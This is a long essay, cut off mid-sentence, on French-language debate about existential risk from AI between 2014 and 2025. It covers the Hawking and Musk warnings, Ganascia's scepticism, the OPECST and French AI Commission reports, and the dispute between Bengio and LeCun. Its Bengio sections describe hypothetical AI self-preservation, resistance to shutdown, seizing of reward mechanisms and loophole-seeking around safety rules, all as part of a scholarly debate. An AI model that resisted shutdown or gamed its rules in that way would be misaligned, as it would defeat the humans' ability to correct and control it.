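# French-language public debate on existential risk from AI, 2014 to 2025

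## The Hawking and Musk warnings and the French replies, 2014 to 2018

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some scientists and company heads believe that artificial intelligence (AI) poses one. Others attribute the idea to science fiction, or think it distracts from harm that AI already does. French speakers have argued about this in public since 2014, mostly in France but also in Québec, French-speaking Switzerland and Belgium.

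The basic argument is that developers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI; in French, IAG), a system that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks, and later a superintelligence, which would far surpass humans at nearly all of them. Such a system might have different aims from the people around it. If it could also outwit them when they tried to correct it or switch it off, they would lose control of it, perhaps permanently. This could happen even if the machine were not conscious and did not hate anyone.

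Before 2023, the usual French label for the subject was the "singularity" (singularité), the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer follow or steer them. The basic argument for existential risk doesn't depend on a singularity, because a person can doubt that one will occur and still worry about losing control of a very capable system.

In March 2017, the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST) devoted a report to AI, largely in response to warnings from Britain and the United States. OPECST is made up of deputies and senators who explain difficult scientific and technological choices to the French parliament before it has to legislate on them.

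### The warnings and the letter

The British physicist Stephen Hawking had written about the subject some months before his remark that made headlines. In May 2014, he and three other scientists published *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, an article about a film then in cinemas. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, could be "our worst mistake in history".

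In December the BBC asked Hawking about the new software that helped him to speak. He answered, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that simple AI had proved very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that a full AI would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. He gave no date and did not explain why such an AI would harm people, so his answer contains at most half of the basic argument.

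Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, he said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that with AI "we're summoning the demon". The demon remark spread around the world, but fewer people noticed that he also leaned towards "some regulatory oversight", national and perhaps international, as reported in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge.

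The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies, then published an open letter, which Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, dates to 11 January 2015. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and Yann LeCun, the French head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became a prominent sceptic about the risk of extinction.

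*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's letter, is mild in tone. The signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, and they do not rule out an end to disease and poverty. They recommend more research, in law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science, so that capable systems remain "robust and beneficial". They write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not predict extinction, and the nearest it comes to a warning is a reference to avoiding "potential pitfalls".

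### The first replies in French

Four days after the BBC broadcast, the French news agency AFP surveyed experts in *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014). Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, found Hawking "over the top". He said Hawking had "no evidence to support" his prediction of a technology that would develop separately from humans. Mathieu Lafourcade, who works on language and AI at the University of Montpellier, called the warning "a little apocalyptic". He pointed out that chess programs already beat people, and that nobody thinks this makes them more intelligent than people.

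Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at the University of Lausanne, took Hawking's side. She was pleased that someone from the hard sciences had finally spoken, since she had been giving a similar warning for years. While Hawking described a machine that takes off by itself, Cerqui described people who hand over more and more responsibility for human life to machines, "one step at a time", until little is left in human hands. Her version doesn't require a self-improving program, and it is less vulnerable to Ganascia's complaint about missing evidence because she was extending a trend that anyone could already observe.

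The British experts in the survey mostly argued about timing. Tony Cohn of Leeds thought full AI was many decades off. Nick Bostrom of Oxford agreed that the danger was not immediate, but he expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually and thought this would bring "significant existential risks".

Le Monde (2014) reported Hawking's warning on 3 December. The Portuguese translation that a Brazilian institute posted the next day closely follows the AFP wire story, which Space Daily carried as *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). It includes the comparison with the *Terminator* films that appears at the top of the AFP story. Le Monde reported Hawking's words, his thoughts on the internet and his fondness for his robotic voice, but it quoted no researcher in reply, whereas the BBC had quoted a chatbot designer who disagreed.

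*Sciences et Avenir*, *Sud Ouest* and *L'Express* also carried the story, according to Gènéthique's *Hawking* (2014). Gènéthique, a press review, had already reported Musk's remark in October and Hawking's article in May. The website Journal du Geek joked that Hawking was "still cross with robots" (toujours fâché avec les robots), in an article that Lirante (2014) reposted in *Stephen Hawking : « L'intelligence artificielle pourrait mettre fin à la race humaine »*. These items suggest that the warning first reached French readers as a famous man's opinion, with little of the argument attached, though they are too few to show which way the French press leaned as a whole.

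In April 2015, *L'Obs* published a longer and more hopeful reply to Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates by Joël de Rosnay (2015), a scientist who advised the head of Universcience, the body that runs two Paris science museums. He wrote that intelligent machines and networks would open "new dimensions of the human brain". This depended on humans being able to keep worldwide control of AI, which Hawking doubted they could do.

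### Ganascia's case against the singularity

Ganascia turned his objection into a book, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), whose subtitle translates as "Should we fear artificial intelligence?" He made roughly the following argument in the book and in related articles and interviews.

1. People use the term "artificial intelligence" for two different things. For the researchers who founded the field in 1956 it was a discipline, the attempt to simulate separate mental faculties on a machine. In popular use it is an artificial being that competes with humans. In The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Ganascia puts the second meaning down to "a fertile imagination" which owes more to science fiction than to experiment.
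2. Machines are autonomous only in a technical sense. A chain of physical causes leads from their sensors to a decision and then to an action, with no human in between. Autonomy in the philosopher's sense means giving oneself one's own law. Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, quotes the book's main example, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much of a reward as it can. The human who sets it up chooses what earns the reward, and the program has no means of changing that choice.
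3. Machines therefore have no will of their own and remain tied to the goals that people give them. They pose, in his words, "no existential threat to humanity".
4. If the evidence is so thin, the belief needs another explanation, and Ganascia finds one in religion. The neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, reviewing the book in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (2017), thought the parallel with the monotheistic faiths and their promise of a better world "striking". The publisher's description of Ganascia's book has the phrase "new millenarianism" (nouveau millénarisme).
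5. The technology companies gain from the alarm. Ganascia compares those who raise it to an arsonist fireman (pompier pyromane), who lights the fire and then turns up to put it out.

In an interview about the book, La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he said that the dangers worth watching were political, because the digital world gives power to forces that are accountable to nobody.

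Two Montréal researchers, Leroux and Larivée (2025), later built on the book in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, adding an objection about forecasting. Believers in the singularity rely on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but this doubling must end when components cannot shrink further. Believers have also changed their predicted dates. The writer Vernor Vinge expected the singularity in 2023 and later said he would be surprised if it had not come by 2030.

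Ganascia's 2014 remark that no data supported Hawking is the weakest part of this debate. Hawking made a conditional claim that once people build a full AI, it will escape their control. Nobody had built one, so there could be no data on its behaviour to support or contradict him. Missing evidence does count against dated forecasts, and the sceptics could point to many that had failed. AFP's survey quoted a book by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on the many predictions, made since the field began in 1956, that AI would arrive within 15 to 25 years. But these failures mostly show that people are bad at forecasting AI. Armstrong interpreted them the same way, and told the OPECST rapporteurs that strong AI might come sooner than expected.

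Ganascia also concedes a point that weakens his conclusion that AI poses no existential threat. AI began with the conjecture that every mental function can be described precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it, and he wrote in 2018 that sixty years of work had neither disproved this nor irrefutably proved it. If the conjecture is still open, a machine that matches humans in everything may be possible. Unless the argument about autonomy is sufficient by itself, the most he can conclude is that we do not know whether AI is an existential threat.

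That argument is better, because it concerns how the machines work. It rules out the film plot in which a robot wakes up and decides to rebel, but it does not address the worry in the 2015 letter that systems might fail to do what people want. A programmer might choose the reward badly and build a system that is very good at earning it. As Ganascia says, the system would have no will of its own and would faithfully follow the goal it received, but here following that goal is the problem. He could answer that people would notice and change the goal. He told La Réserve Magazine that he was convinced humans "will always maintain power" over such decisions, but that is the point in dispute, and the arguments above do not establish it.

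The comparison to an arsonist fireman fits Musk, who had money in AI companies, much better than it fits Hawking or Cerqui. It gives the public a reason to discount warnings from people with a financial stake in AI, but those warnings can still be right.

### The OPECST report of March 2017

Ganascia was among the experts who spoke at OPECST's public hearing on AI in January 2017. The Senate's economic affairs committee had asked for the study a year earlier, and OPECST assigned it to a deputy, Claude de Ganay, and a senator, Dominique Gillot, who had a little over six months to complete it. They heard from sceptics, but the annexes to their report also list visits to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study existential risk, and a hearing with the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle, a group opposed to AI. The account of that hearing fills about ten pages.

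The result was *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017, "For a controlled, useful and demystified AI"). The rapporteurs date AI's arrival in public debate to the letter of January 2015. They find it striking that "no serious argument" (aucun argument sérieux) supported this first warning of a presumed "malevolent drift" (dérive malveillante), and they hold that the warning still fed irrational fears.

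The charge is odd because the letter does not predict malevolent drift and so has no reason to argue for it. De Ganay and Gillot describe the letter as an alert to the public and a demand for ethical rules, but the signatories had asked for research. The rapporteurs seem to have been answering Hawking and Musk, or the headlines about them, and to have attributed the claim to a letter that both men had signed.

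They had practical reasons for their impatience. They thought French AI research already suffered because the public associated it with catastrophe, and that France could lose its strengths in the field to the United States, China or Japan. So they advised against heavy legal constraints on research and against broad use of the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. In the last of their fifteen proposals, they called for vigilance about "spectacular and alarmist uses" (usages spectaculaires et alarmistes) of the concept of AI. They wrote in their summary that an imminent superintelligence is not among the short- and medium-term risks and "belongs to fantasy" (relève du fantasme).

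The tone changes nearly two hundred pages later, where the rapporteurs write in a heading on page 195 that the singularity "may, in the long term, constitute a risk" (peut, à long terme, constituer un risque). They use "singularity" to mean the shift from weak AI, which does particular tasks, to strong AI, which would rival human intelligence in general. On page 197 they write that denying the possibility of strong AI "makes no sense" (n'a pas de sens). They give one sentence to Armstrong's view that it may come early. They also mention a Google experiment in which two AI systems, trained to protect their communications, found encryption methods that nobody had taught them.

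Most of the pages that follow present the opposing view. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, holds that a machine would need to perceive itself and grasp the meaning of its actions before it could be as intelligent as a human. The sociologist Dominique Cardon sees a temptation to project human reasoning onto future machines. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist, objects to talk of a machine beating a man at Go, because the machine depends on the work of a hundred engineers. LeCun says many of the disaster scenarios come from people who do not know the field's limits. The rapporteurs themselves are drawn to the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rulebook, without understanding anything. On this view, a computer also follows rules without understanding.

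All this can be read consistently to mean that strong AI could exist some day and could then be dangerous, but is not close. The summary says only that the reality of the long-term threat "is not certain" (n'est pas certaine), which means about the same as "may constitute a risk". The emphasis is very different, though, because the summary refers to fantasy and unfounded catastrophism, and readers learn that there may be a risk only if they reach page 195.

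The reasoning is also inconsistent, which is a more serious fault. On page 198 of the report, de Ganay and Gillot reject any pronouncement on when strong AI will arrive, because nobody can demonstrate it scientifically. They apply this rule to people who say "soon", but their own answer, "not in the short or medium term", is also a pronouncement on timing, and they state it with full confidence. They even cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as reassurance, though his view is that nobody can predict the date.

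Much of the rapporteurs' evidence also does not address whether people could stop a machine. The Chinese room argument is about whether a machine understands, and a system that understood nothing might still be hard to stop. The rapporteurs play down AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because it could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. That was true, but it described one program in one year. Leroux and Larivée, who have no sympathy for the singularity, report that the language model GPT-4 did better on the American bar exam than 90 per cent of future lawyers.

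If a danger is possible but nobody can say when it will arise, it makes sense to study it early. The 2015 letter had asked for something close to this, so the rapporteurs' own premises partly support the document they dismissed. They act on those premises in one place, where they discuss loss of control in engineering terms without mentioning the singularity. Their second proposal would require that people be able to interrupt any AI system or robot with real or virtual "red buttons" (boutons rouges), though they acknowledge that stopping a system abruptly may itself do serious harm. Chatila went further and told them that by the time anyone reaches for the button "it is already too late" (c'est déjà trop tard), so operators must watch the system constantly and catch deviations early.

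Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits, and even death, through technology. The report's rapporteurs also call such ideas "chimeras" or "smokescreens" (écrans de fumée) that keep people from asking the real questions. This is an early French example of a criticism that became common after 2023.

### Attali and the Villani report

Some French-language voices, meanwhile, took the warnings more seriously. Campus, the magazine of the University of Geneva, wrote in 2017 that world-famous scientists and the heads of most large technology companies now judged the hypothesis of a threat from AI "serious" (jugée sérieuse). It then interviewed the French economist and essayist Jacques Attali, who thought the threat was real but needed to be qualified.

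The next official French text was a report on AI strategy, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, which the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani delivered at the end of March 2018. Kyrou, a journalist who writes on science fiction, examined how the report handles the subject. On the first page of the introduction, Villani writes that AI has always developed alongside "the most delirious" imaginings (les imaginaires les plus délirants), which have shaped how the public sees AI and how researchers see their own work. He names *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Blade Runner* and *Her*.

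Villani placed short science-fiction stories between his chapters. In one of them, connected AIs look after the forests and waters of a French island, while a "SuperBrain Project" lets an AI develop without direction, like a child whose parents watch from a distance. The characters think the project is useless, "a toy for researchers" (un jouet pour des chercheurs). Kyrou reads the story as a European reply to the Silicon Valley dream of a superintelligence that might overtake humanity. In the introduction and the stories, Villani presents superintelligence as something people imagine and does not discuss how likely it is. De Ganay and Gillot had wanted to clear the fictions out of the debate, but Villani kept them and commissioned some friendlier ones.

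## The 2023 open letters and the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun

In 2018 Villani could still treat superintelligence as material for short stories. That became harder at the end of 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write on almost any subject. It gained a million users in six days and had about 100 million monthly users after two months, according to *ChatGPT* (Antsiforova, Azzam and colleagues, 2024), a dossier by engineering students at Mines Paris. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Two open texts about the dangers of AI appeared in English that spring, and French speakers argued about both.

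### The Pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The longer of the two is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the Pause letter), dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, which also published the mild letter of 2015. The Pause letter asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asks for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems, ways to tell real content from synthetic, and liability for harm that AI causes.

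"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute's open letter, gives its reasons as four questions: should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and risk "loss of control of our civilization"? Only the last two concern existential risk, and the letter does not use the word "extinction". Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May, and the count later reached 31,810.

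On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to society at large. It proposes no measures. The organisers kept the text short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, which people had found hard, and to show how many experts shared that concern. Hundreds of people signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and adds that Meta's leaders had not signed.

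Someone worried about propaganda and jobs could sign the Pause letter without believing that AI might cause human extinction, and the head of a laboratory could sign the Statement while continuing to train models. French commentators nevertheless often conflated the two texts, and the French government's AI Commission made a mistake about them in 2024. In *Les risques de l'IA*, a study for the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), Pajot (2024) counts the Pause letter among open letters that denounce existential risk, and says it demanded a moratorium on research as well as on models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had already stated, two days after the press reported the letter, that the pause covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4.

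### The French press and the French-speaking signatories

On 29 March 2023 the business daily Les Echos published a full French translation of the Pause letter, *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*. The translator toned down the strangest part, changing "digital minds" to "digital systems" (systèmes numériques) and the "nonhuman minds" that might replace us to "non-human systems" (systèmes non humains). The word "general" is also missing where the signatories cite OpenAI on artificial general intelligence. The newspaper's closing note named three signatories: Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the essayist Yuval Noah Harari. None is a French speaker, so, as in 2014, the warning reached the public under the names of foreign celebrities.

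Besides Bengio, the Future of Life Institute listed several French-speaking signatories, including Valérie Pisano, who ran Mila, his AI institute in Montréal, and two researchers in Belgium, Yves Deville of UCLouvain and Marco Dorigo of the Université libre de Bruxelles. It also listed Vincent Corruble, Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers of the Sorbonne. Chatila and Devillers are surprising signatories because OPECST had quoted both as sceptics in 2017. The list doesn't include their reasons, but they could have signed without changing their minds about strong AI, since the letter's first question is about propaganda. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist in Grenoble who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, signed the Statement.

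LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the Pause letter and said he disagreed with its premise. On 28 April he told Le Monde that the idea of slowing AI research was akin to "a new obscurantism" (un nouvel obscurantisme), a remark that Antsiforova and colleagues quote. By June the French press was examining the people who gave the warning as well as the warning itself, and Le Monde ran an article that month on "the return of technological utopias" (le retour d'utopies technologiques) behind AI.

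### Bengio's case

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He had signed the 2015 letter but, by his own account, did not take the danger seriously for years. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he knew the arguments from books and conversations, but they affected him only after ChatGPT appeared, when he thought about his children's future.

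Bengio also had a professional reason. He writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years and now expects it in 5 to 20. He was surprised by how much language models had improved with more data and computing power alone, and he thought a few modest changes to the algorithms might be enough to get the rest of the way to superhuman AI.

Bengio sees several ways in which a machine could come to protect its own existence. Somebody might give it that goal, since a few people say they would welcome AI as a successor to humanity. The goal might also arise unintentionally, because staying switched on would help a system with almost any task, as would gaining more power and knowledge. Finally, a system that learns to earn rewards might find a way to take over the mechanism that delivers them, and it would then have to stop people from taking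 the mechanism back.

Ganascia had argued that machines stay tied to the goals people give them. Bengio agrees that people set the goals but thinks the danger begins there. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he imagines an AI with a main goal and a list of safety rules in ordinary language. The rules work if the goal is easy to reach within them, but if it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find readings of the rules that fit their wording but not their purpose. Company lawyers do this with tax law, and legislators amend the law afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to amend the rules for an AI cleverer than the lawyers.

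He does not claim to know that any of this will happen. For his 2023 readers he broke the risk into four statements and asked them to supply their own probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately order it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A holds, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
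- D: if A holds and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, assuming they are independent. A reader who puts A at 50 per cent, B at 10, C at 20 and D at 80 gets a risk of a little under 3 per cent. That reader thinks we will probably be fine, but few people would board an aeroplane with the same chance of crashing.

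Bengio thinks uncertainty calls for precaution, because laws and treaties take years and nobody can promise that strong AI will take longer. De Ganay and Gillot had instead treated the lack of a date for strong AI as a reason for calm. Bengio rejects the charge that he is repeating Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability, however tiny. He answers that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. He admits that such guesses cannot be the only basis for policy, but a sceptic would need good grounds for a figure near zero.

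### LeCun's case

LeCun has made his case mainly in interviews, talks and social media posts. He accepts that machines will one day surpass humans, but denies that this would make them want to rule. He argues that the drive to dominate evolved in species that live in hierarchies and has little to do with intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are clever but mostly solitary, and they show no interest in ruling one another. Among humans, the people who seek power are seldom the cleverest. Machines did not evolve this way, so they would have the drive only if someone built it in.

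LeCun's second argument is that human-level AI will need a different design from the language models that alarmed Bengio. A language model learns from text and produces its answer one fragment at a time. LeCun holds that such a system has no real model of the physical world, cannot plan properly, and makes errors that accumulate as the answer grows longer. He also argues that a small child learns far more from sight and touch than a model can learn from text. In his view, human-level AI will need an internal model of how the world responds to actions, and it is foolish to regulate a machine whose design nobody yet knows.

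LeCun also expects this design to make AI safe. He proposes systems that predict the results of their actions and can choose only those that satisfy fixed objectives, including guardrails such as not harming people. Engineers would start with machines much less capable than humans and improve the guardrails as they went. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made reliable through decades of careful work without first proving that they would be safe. In late 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company to pursue this research.

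### Where the two part

Bengio and LeCun argued publicly on Facebook in October 2023. LeCun urged AI scientists who did not believe in extinction scenarios to speak up, and he defended open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, as the best way to make AI safe. Bengio compared releasing very powerful systems to handing out weapons. In July 2024, Bengio granted that open models probably did more good than harm at the time. He objected to letting company heads decide on future releases, because nobody can recall a model once it is released and because good AIs might not stop a bad one in time. He argued, for example, that a rogue AI with a biological weapon would not have to fear catching the disease.

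Bengio and LeCun disagree less about language models than their tone suggests. Bengio accepted that the systems of 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people, and that closing the gap might take new breakthroughs. But AlphaGo already planned better than humans at Go, so he thought the missing step might be to combine that ability with the broad knowledge of a language model. Language models have since become far better at reasoning and at long tasks. This counts against LeCun's view that they will not lead to human-level AI, but it doesn't affect his other two arguments.

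LeCun's argument about domination, though appealing, misses Bengio's main worry. Bengio describes a machine that resists being switched off only because it could not otherwise finish its task, which requires neither ambition nor evolution. LeCun's better answer is the guardrails, since a system that can consider only permitted actions would not consider resisting. But someone has to write down what is permitted, so Bengio's point about loopholes applies. Much therefore depends on whether people can specify guardrails that hold against a very capable system, and neither man can settle this by argument.

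Like Hawking in 2014, LeCun is making a claim about how a machine will behave before anyone has built it. He may be right. But he claims that designers will make it safe, whereas Bengio claims only that they might not, and the weaker claim needs less support. The comparison with jet engines has a related weakness, because engineers learned from crashes that the rest of the world survived. It works if AI improves gradually and the early failures are small. Bengio most fears that someone will find a better algorithm, run it on existing hardware and get a sudden jump in ability.

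LeCun and Bengio also disagree about what to build. LeCun proposes a safe system that has goals and strict limits. Bengio would prefer one that has no goals and only answers questions truthfully, though he notes that people could turn even that into an agent. Programmers had already turned ChatGPT into one with Auto-GPT, a program that calls on it repeatedly to pursue a goal by itself. Bengio therefore asks for laws as well as better designs.

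### The Montréal dialogue

On 14 August 2023, Bengio put his case to scholars from other fields at a panel he had initiated in Montréal. Three Québec bodies organised it: Obvia (a research network on the social effects of AI), the research consortium IVADO, and Mila. The participants' written answers appeared in Obvia's *Les risques majeurs de l'IA générative* (2024).

Bengio named three dangers, in the order in which he expected them: deliberate misuse, such as for disinformation or biological weapons, excessive concentration of power, and loss of control. He considered loss of control the most uncertain and potentially the worst. He also wrote that a singularity was not very plausible, because many problems cannot be solved with limited computing power, however intelligent the machine. French sceptics had attacked the idea of a singularity for years. Bengio, the best-known French speaker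 warning of existential risk, shared their doubts about it but did not change his conclusion about the risk.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure of McGill University answered him most directly. Maclure thinks existing systems pose major risks and wants binding law, but he sees nothing in recent progress to suggest that an uncontrollable superintelligence is "imminent, or even likely" (imminente, ou même vraisemblable). Animal intelligence is the product of a long biological evolution, and in humans it is tied to desire, emotion and a living body. Some of its properties may be impossible to reproduce in inorganic matter. He points out that a person can believe this without believing in anything supernatural.

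Maclure admits that these theories are speculative. Bengio later replied to such objections in general, saying that what a system can do is what matters and how it does it is a distraction.

Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke, saw a difficulty with the international agreements Bengio wanted. States have hardly managed to stop the spread of cyberweapons, because each copies any innovation that gives a rival an advantage. He expected powerful states to try to control what others do with AI while avoiding limits on themselves. He still recommended the nuclear non-proliferation regime as the model to follow, despite its faults.

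Sonja Solomun, a communication researcher at McGill, put the concentration of power first. A handful of companies already make decisions that affect billions of people, and she wanted society to ask whether some systems should exist at all before asking how to make them safe. Caroline Lequesne, a jurist at the Université Côte d'Azur in France, accepted that the darkest scenarios were possible, "even probable" (voire probables), though not proven. She thought governments should prepare for such risks, but that giving them all their energy would mean "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future" (le sacrifice du présent au nom d'un hypothétique futur), when people already suffer from pornographic deepfakes and from AI that manipulates public opinion.

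### The diversion argument

Critics of the open letters often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms or serves the companies that spread it. Lequesne's objection is a careful version of this criticism, and Ganascia's comparison with an arsonist fireman was an early one. Pajot gives the fullest French account of the interests involved.

Pajot describes two loud camps from Silicon Valley, enthusiasts and alarmists, which sometimes include the same people. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warn of disaster while racing to build AGI, and in Pajot's view they work to limit the regulation they pretend to want. Warnings can also help a company commercially, because licences and moratoriums hold back competitors, and lawmakers who are busy with the distant future have less time for tax, copyright or the social effects of products already on sale. Pajot names the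 Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety among the groups that lobby on extinction risk with money from technology magnates who have invested heavily in AI. He sees their influence in Washington, where one such funder reportedly paid for a network of congressional staff, and in the 2023 State of the Union speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

Much of this money comes from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its early members mostly gave to charities that fight poverty and disease, contrary to Pajot's claim that the movement first focused on improving society through AI and then moved on to existential risk. But he is right that many members now rank AI among the greatest dangers, and that a small circle of donors can give one concern great political weight.

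The argument is strongest when it does not depend on bad faith. Even if every signatory is sincere, parliaments have limited time, and companies prefer rules for machines that do not exist to rules for those they sell, so they will happily support whoever talks about the former. The public then gets less protection than it should.

Like Ganascia's comparison, though, the argument does not show that the risk is unreal. The suspicion applies to both sides, since Pajot himself lists Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, among the large tech companies that back open-source AI because they have fallen behind or profit from an open market.

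Bengio says that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention away from present harms. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to ignore future sea levels just because droughts are already happening. In 2023 he argued that attention to existential risk had done more than any earlier effort to speed up discussion of regulation, and so to help with present harms. He also thinks both kinds of harm require largely the same institutions, with audits, tests and public oversight, because biased systems and rogue ones both fail to do what people want. In 2024 he added that the quarrel mostly helps those who want no regulation.

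His claim about attention is as hard to check as the critics' claim, because neither side measures what lawmakers would otherwise have done. The point about shared institutions is sounder, since a regulator able to inspect a model for discrimination already has some of what it needs to inspect it for worse dangers. But the overlap is only partial. In Montréal, Bengio's most important proposal on cybersecurity was that developers register language models that can program above a certain level and keep them off the open internet. That would not help a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake. Since a law against deepfakes would not make a future system easier to switch off either, a government with time for only one bill would still have to choose between the two problems.

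## The French AI Commission's report of 2024 and its critics

On 19 September 2023, a few weeks before LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook, the French government set up an Artificial Intelligence Commission with LeCun among its members. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne wanted it to make ambitious but realistic proposals that would "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris, led the commission. Its fifteen members met weekly until February 2024 and gave their report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March.

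Several of the commission's fifteen members worked for companies that build AI, including LeCun at Meta and Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral, the Paris start-up behind France's best-known language models, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it. A jurist, several researchers and a trade unionist also took part. None of the fifteen had a public record of warning about extinction. They approved the text by "majority consensus", so readers can't attribute any particular sentence to LeCun or Mensch.

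The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is mostly an investment plan. The commission recommends €5 billion of public money a year for five years, a €10 billion fund for AI companies, more computing power and extensive training. The report discusses extinction in its long opening chapter, "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", which consists of questions a worried citizen might ask.

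### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

The Commission answers this question with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant", and adds that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity". Hardly anyone had claimed that today's systems would do so. Bengio was worried about systems that might exist in five to twenty years, and the Statement on AI Risk gave no date.

The Commission then misdescribes the warning it is answering. It writes that in spring 2023, 60 experts and celebrities signed a text that gave preventing extinction the same priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This is clearly the Statement, but the footnote cites the Pause letter, which came out two months earlier, made a different request and doesn't mention extinction. The number is wrong for both texts, because hundreds of people signed the Statement and tens of thousands signed the letter. A reader who didn't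 follow the footnote would think the warning had far less support than it had. The mistake is small in a long report, but it occurs in the section's only description of what the other side believes.

The Commission cites an online survey in which 68 per cent of French respondents supported a pause in AI development. Support was higher in the United States, at 74 per cent, and in China, at 79 per cent. Ipsos ran the survey for the insurer AXA in May and June 2023, with 3,226 experts in 50 countries and 19,000 members of the public in 15 countries. The public samples were representative of each country's adults.

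The Commission dates the 68 per cent figure to "one year after the launch of ChatGPT", but Ipsos asked the question about six months after the launch, when the open letters were in the news. The other figure in the same sentence, that 77 per cent of the French call AI a real revolution, is from the autumn. The Commission gives neither the wording of the question nor people's reasons. People worried about losing their jobs would have said yes, as would people worried about human extinction. The survey is therefore decent evidence that in mid-2023 most French people wanted AI to slow down, but weak evidence of how many believed in existential risk.

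The Commission treats the result as a fear to be put in perspective and does not discuss whether a pause is a good idea. It says that every technology that changed daily life has frightened people. Some wrongly thought that the speed of trains would blind passengers, but railways did cause serious accidents that the authorities had to deal with. In 1900 people were afraid of being electrocuted in the street. The Commission concludes that AI has real risks too, and that the response must be proportionate and not deprive people of the benefits.

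The comparison with trains is a fair reminder that alarm about new technology is common and often exaggerated. It is little help in judging the risk of extinction, however, because nobody expected a train to resist its driver's attempt to stop it. The comparison works only if AI will remain a tool that does not resist human control, and Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether it will.

The Commission sorts the risks into three groups:

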